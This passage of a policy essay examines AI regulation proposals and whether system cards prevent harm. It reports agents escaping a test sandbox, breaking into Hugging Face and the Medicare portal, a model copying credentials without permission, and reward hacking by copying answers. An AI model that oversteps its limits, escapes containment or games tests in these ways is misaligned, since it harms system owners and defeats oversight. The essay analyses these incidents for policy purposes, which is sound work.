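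In an open letter that Uuk describes, a group of campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify figures such as training compute and test results. This is a reasonable request, because the law already lets the Commission check developers' claims, but doing so requires people with the time and skill.

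### Proposals for the United States

Congress is considering three bills that would go beyond the state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The table compares them with two voluntary approaches.

| Proposal | Who examines the model or company | Who can stop a release |
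|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Auditors the company hires | The company |
| Standards agreed by the industry | The companies, or a body they set up | The companies, by agreement |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent verification organisations | The government, if a model is dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government, which must approve each advanced model |
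| SAFE AI Act, a draft | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary, if a model is unacceptably dangerous |

At the end of November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared standards to keep people in control of AI. Under their plan, developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. An industry standards body could write such limits faster than Congress and update them as models improve. But its members would have a strong incentive to choose limits they expected to meet, and a company that disliked the limits could leave.

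Many advocacy groups reject this approach. In September, ARI (2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, urged the Senate to require independent audits and to have the government set binding standards. They also asked it not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

The three bills meet that last request, since none would override stronger state laws. This is a marked change for FRONTIER. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version as an attempt to replace a patchwork of state rules with uniform national ones. Obernolte, who sponsored that version, has not formally joined the revised one. The revised FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three bills and contains no binding federal safety standards.

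Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system under which developers could not release an advanced model without approval. Hashim and colleagues think the act would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law, but the current review is voluntary.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, which would address the risk of a model doing harm while still in the laboratory. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended harm their models did to third parties. The government could also limit how quickly a developer's models gained new abilities. The draft has one Republican backer. Most of it would take effect 18 months after becoming law, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency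 orders to halt a model almost immediately.

Developers are also trying to shape the legislation. Anthropic circulated a draft bill to lawmakers, which *Politico* published in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

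### Objections to auditors and approval

Critics of audits worry that auditors will come to serve the companies they check. An auditor that a developer chooses and pays has a reason to keep the client happy. Credit rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the sellers of mortgage securities paid for the ratings.

The July version of FRONTIER included rules to limit this. It would have banned auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and banned fees that depended on the result. A verification organisation could also have lost its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately safe, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would encourage strictness, but auditors might also list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves. Auditors would also still want developers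 to hire them again. The EU's method limits this conflict of interest better because the Commission picks the expert.

The shortage of experts is a bigger obstacle, and it makes capture harder to avoid. The people who understand frontier models best mostly work for the developers, used to, or soon will. *Trust but Verify* discloses that one of its authors now works at Anthropic and one of its advisers at OpenAI, while another author has joined the California office that receives SB 53's confidential reports. These ties don't discredit their work, but they show how small the field is. A strict ban on recent contracts with developers would exclude many of the evaluators who have tested these models. The EU rule asks the Commission to consider such ties without automatically disqualifying anyone, which is probably as strict as it can be without losing too many qualified evaluators.

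Albergotti (2026) argues in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* that laws such as SB 813 go out of date almost as soon as they pass, and that overseeing AI may prove impossible or too expensive. Legislators can partly avoid the first problem by leaving the tests out of the statute. Under the July FRONTIER text, for example, a verification organisation would have had to show how its methods would keep up with the technology, and would have lost its licence if they became obsolete. The objection about cost is harder to answer, but the July bill placed the heaviest duties on companies that can afford an auditor, namely those that had spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years.

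Approval before release adds delay, which can itself do harm. A model that finds security flaws is useful to defenders as well as attackers, and a long review would leave defenders without it while rivals abroad caught up. A short review can be inconclusive, as Apollo's three days with Astra were. A regulator that approved models on that basis might give the public more confidence than the evidence justified. Developers also change models and safeguards after release, so the law would have to specify which changes need new approval.

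The power to refuse a release could also be misused for political ends. An official could hold up a model because its developer had criticised the government, or demand changes to its answers in return for permission. The federal memo on "unbiased" AI shows that an administration can have firm views about what models say. Refusals in the EU could also cause a trade dispute, since most of the leading developers are American and, as McNeil notes, large EU fines on US technology companies have already annoyed President Trump.

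A law could reduce this risk by limiting refusals to a short list of dangers, such as biological weapons and loss of control, and by requiring written reasons, a deadline and a quick appeal to a court. Judges would still find it hard to second-guess an agency about a virology test, especially if the evidence were secret. An emergency power to halt a model, like the EU's, is easier to defend than a licence for every release, because the government has to explain why it is intervening. But it depends on officials learning about the danger before release, and they could not recall an open-weight model afterwards.

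## How far documentation can make AI safer

Documentation prevents harm only if someone notices a hazard, measures it and describes it truthfully, and someone with the power to act reads the description and acts on it. As an illustration, if each of these five steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed about 33% of the time (0.8^5). Making the description always truthful would raise that only to 41%. In practice the steps aren't independent, because a company in a hurry will probably do several of them badly.

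### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had weakened their refusals for the test and left off the filters that normally block hacking. The models worked in an isolated environment where they could install software packages but were not supposed to reach the open internet. OpenAI (2026) reported in a blog post on 21 July that the models got online through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied the packages. They guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test, broke into its systems and took the answers.

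Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report that OpenAI published in August. The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI had two warnings before the attack. The table also gives the approximate date of the escape, which IT Pro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* takes from Reuters.

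| Date in 2026 | What happened | Where it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI's technical report, 26 August |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue | The same report |
| 9 July | OpenAI publishes the GPT-5.6 system card | The card itself |
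| About 11 to 13 July | Agents leave the test environment and go on to attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face's own post, in mid-July |
| 19 July | Agents begin a break-in that gives them administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud | OpenAI's technical report |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models attacked Hugging Face | Its blog post |

In the summary of its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the model Sol could find pieces of an attack but was "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". Later in the card, OpenAI reported that Sol went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, and occasionally bypassed important security restrictions. In one case, a job could not read its cloud files, so Sol searched for hidden login credentials and copied them to another machine without permission.

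The passage about restrictions was a real warning, and at least one outsider treated it as one. thezvi read the card during the limited preview in June and calculated in *GPT-5.6* that Sol bypassed restrictions in about one of every 400 agentic coding tasks, or 2,500 per million, in ways a reasonable user would strongly object to. OpenAI called the rates low. thezvi disagreed and added, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, that an overeager model willing to get around restrictions could cause unlimited trouble.

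The model card's reassuring passage looks worse in hindsight, although it may have been accurate. The card covered only the three models that OpenAI was putting on sale, and an unreleased research model did most of the work at Hugging Face. OpenAI said it had never intended to release the research model, so a requirement to publish a report at release would not have applied to it.

A fuller card would probably not have prevented the attack. OpenAI left the May and June warnings out of the card's six main points. If it had included them, Hugging Face would have had only a few days to prepare, with no reason to think it was the target. OpenAI's own staff had known about the escapes for weeks and could have stopped the evaluation. A rule to halt the test after any escape would have helped them more than a better report. A developer can put such a rule in its safety framework, and SB 53 would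 then require a large developer to follow it.

### The Medicare break-in

In June, an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. The Australian government revealed the incident in September. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, writes that officials were furious with OpenAI for taking months to disclose it.

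The closest published warning was OpenAI's advice in the GPT-5.6 cards to supervise the model on long coding tasks. This can help a customer, but it doesn't protect the owner of a computer that someone else's agent breaks into. No card could have named the portal as a target. After the break-in, Australian officials needed prompt notice of which files the agent had opened, which a better card would not have provided.

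Even a message sent promptly has to reach someone who knows what to do with it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra.

### Hazards that nobody looks for

A developer can report only what it has noticed. The test that led to the Hugging Face attack was meant to measure a danger, and OpenAI discovered only afterwards that its training had sometimes encouraged the behaviour behind the attack. For example, one agent that was supposed to recreate a program exploited a flaw to read the original, copied the answer and received a reward for succeeding.

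Disclosure rules can also discourage developers from testing for problems. Suppose a test costs $100,000 and has a 10% chance of finding a problem that the developer must publish, at a cost of $20 million in delays, lost sales and lawsuits. The expected cost of running the test is $2.1 million, so a developer that cared only about money would skip it unless it expected to save more than that by fixing the problem early. SB 53 has this weakness because a developer with a thinner safety framework has less to disclose. The EU guards against it better by requiring developers to use state-of-the-art tests.

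Events after July were more encouraging than this calculation suggests. In the weeks after the attack became public, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. OpenAI's announcement may have prompted them to check their own records, or at least made it less damaging to admit what they found.

Near misses are especially easy to leave out. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how OpenAI's agents took over a wiki but stole nothing and did no measurable harm. OpenAI reported the incident to the European Commission, but the article notes that there is no obvious reporting deadline when a model behaves in unintended ways without causing concrete damage. The escapes that OpenAI's staff saw in late May seem to fit that description, and a report on them would have been much more useful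 than one written after the attack.

### The people who write the reports

Readers of a system card also depend on the people who wrote it. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October 2026 and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to.

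Robinson's criticism is a reason to want more independent checks on OpenAI's reports, because Robinson knew how the company produced them and outsiders can't see that process. The criticism doesn't show that any particular report was false, and OpenAI's reply has some support, since the company delayed the release of Astra while it reconsidered its safety practices after the attack. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* reports that Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's Safety Systems team, and Chloé Bakalar, reportedly its only dedicated ethicist, also left. A company can keep publishing cards in the same format after losing the people who were most willing to argue about their contents.

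The Hugging Face attack shows how hard it can be to check a developer's version of events. OpenAI wrote that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity, but Reuters' sources said the company did not know what had happened until Hugging Face wrote about it. DIGITAL SME, a European association of small technology companies, complained that almost everything known about the incident came from the company responsible.

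Hugging Face filled in some of the gaps with a 23-page report. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted it with the short update that OpenAI had added to its blog post. OpenAI also arranged for two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. A victim with good records can be an excellent check on a developer, but most victims would have far less expertise than Hugging Face.

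### Readers with the power to act

thezvi understood the GPT-5.6 card well but had no authority over OpenAI. The officials who do have authority may not get the information or, like the EU's small evaluation unit, may not have enough experts to interpret it.

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai.

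The complaint is reasonable, but it isn't clear that the law entitled the EU to anything more. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, notes that it is also unclear whether the AI Act's reporting rules cover unreleased models. DIGITAL SME argues that OpenAI did have a duty to report serious incidents involving Sol. According to MLex (2026), lawmakers and legal experts are now asking whether the Act needs updating.

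The United States has a similar gap. Toner (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, argues that no existing policy on frontier models would have required OpenAI to tell the public or any government about the attack. This is probably right. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but most of the definition involves death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

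Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks it is a mistake to tie oversight to a model's release, because companies use their most advanced models internally first. She proposes, among other things, running the usual release tests on a company's best internal model at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter. This would have given outsiders some information about the research model. But the attack happened during a test, so more testing would also require better containment.

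Toner's other suggestion, borrowed from banking, is to place government examiners inside the companies, which would probably have helped more. An examiner who learned in late May that agents were reaching the internet could have asked why the evaluation was still running. Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a narrower step, requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

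### Models that no longer match their documents

A report can become inaccurate within a month of publication. In August, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna in ChatGPT, while people using its coding tool Codex still got the July versions. The new versions kept the old names, so OpenAI published a new card that distinguished them by month. Publishing the card was good practice, but a customer who looks up "GPT-5.6 Sol" still has to work out which card applies to which product.

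Open-weight models are harder to keep track of because their developers don't control what happens to the copies. If someone trains away a model's refusals, the original card describes safeguards that the altered version no longer has. Few such changes are large enough to require new documentation under the EU's guidelines.

Chae and colleagues note that many open-weight models learn partly from the outputs of other models, but their model cards rarely explain this consistently. A downstream developer can't tell whether a model refuses certain requests because of its own developer's safety training or because of an earlier model, and so can't easily judge what else the model might have inherited. Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" that would record a model's ancestry, the sources of its safety training, and tests of how it fails under attack.

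They also found that cards do little to control how people use a model. Only 106 of the 500 cards they studied mentioned an acceptable use policy, and 61.4% of the models had permissive open-source licences, which leave little legal room for restrictions on use. A better card would help an honest company choose and modify a model safely, but it would not restrain someone who wants to misuse the model.

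### The case for documentation

The California Report, by Bommasani and colleagues, gives the strongest general argument for documentation. AI testing is not yet a rigorous science, so legislators have to decide with limited evidence. Rules that make companies publish information can produce the evidence for better rules later. Transparency can also make companies more accountable, help customers choose between them and increase public trust.

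Members of Congress have already used disclosures in this way. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which cites the Hugging Face attack. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to be technically able to throttle their models. OpenAI and Hugging Face had both disclosed the attack voluntarily, so this example supports disclosure in general more than it supports any existing law.

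Documentation also lets others enforce a company's promises. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of leaving risk tiers out of its system cards only because OpenAI had published a framework that specifically promised them, rather than a vague assurance that it takes safety seriously. Outsiders can challenge the evidence too, as thezvi did by questioning whether one case in 400 was a low rate.

Documentation requirements are a small burden for the largest developers, which were writing long system cards before any law required them. The burden is greater for a small company, and time spent on reports leaves experts less time to fix the problems those reports describe. But the experts would have to collect most of the information anyway to decide whether a model was safe to release.

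Besides published documents, Bommasani and colleagues recommend whistleblower protections, outside evaluations and a system for reporting harm after release, because even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious incident. The Medicare case supports harm reporting more than it supports longer model cards.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

Other industries have had compulsory disclosure for much longer, and restaurant hygiene is one of the best-known examples. In 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a letter grade after each inspection, which they had to display in the window. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared the county with the rest of California. It found that inspection scores rose and customers' spending became more sensitive to hygiene. Hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%, so the grade cards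 seemed to have made people safer.

In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the finding that hygiene grades reduced illness in Los Angeles, using more hospital data and adding cases of illness that doctors and laboratories must report by law. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before Los Angeles introduced the grades, so illness would have fallen as the outbreak ended, with or without them. When they applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit.

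The later study is more convincing, because a policy in Los Angeles can't explain an equal fall in counties that didn't adopt it. It doesn't prove that the grades had no effect on health, but it removes the best-known evidence that they did. Restaurants may also have learned to score better on inspections without making anyone safer. An AI developer could similarly raise its model's refusal rate on a standard set of prompts without making a serious attack less likely.

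The comparison is discouraging for AI documentation. Government inspectors awarded restaurant grades, anyone could understand them, and customers saw them when choosing where to eat. Developers usually write their own system cards, which are long and technical, and the people an AI agent harms may never have chosen to use it. But system cards don't depend only on ordinary customers, because a regulator, a rival company or a single expert can act on a detail that everyone else misses.

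Researchers will also find it harder to measure whether AI documentation works. Food poisoning is common enough that they can compare rates across counties and years, whereas legislators hope that catastrophic AI incidents will never happen. Counts of smaller incidents could help, but better reporting would make those counts rise at first even if models were becoming safer.

### Whether documentation gives false reassurance

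Newsom objected that SB 1047 might give the public a false sense of security, and documentation can do the same. Someone who read only the summary of the GPT-5.6 card on 9 July would have learned that Sol could not complete an attack on a well-defended target. Within days, Sol had taken part in an attack that gained full control of at least one Hugging Face server.

The damage from such reassurance depends on who relies on it. Most people who download open-weight models don't seem to choose them for their safety documentation. Hugging Face also had little reason to rely on the card, because it wasn't running the test. Legislators are probably at greater risk, because a law that produces hundreds of pages of safety reports can look successful even if nobody acts on them. If Congress replaced the state laws with a simple disclosure rule, those reports could become an excuse to delay stronger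 measures.

Without the documents, however, legislators would know less and the hazards would still exist. A better remedy is for developers to state the limits of each reassuring result next to it. In the sentence describing what Sol could not do, OpenAI could have added that the finding did not apply to models it was using only internally, and disclosed whether any of those were more capable. Officials would then have known what to ask about next.
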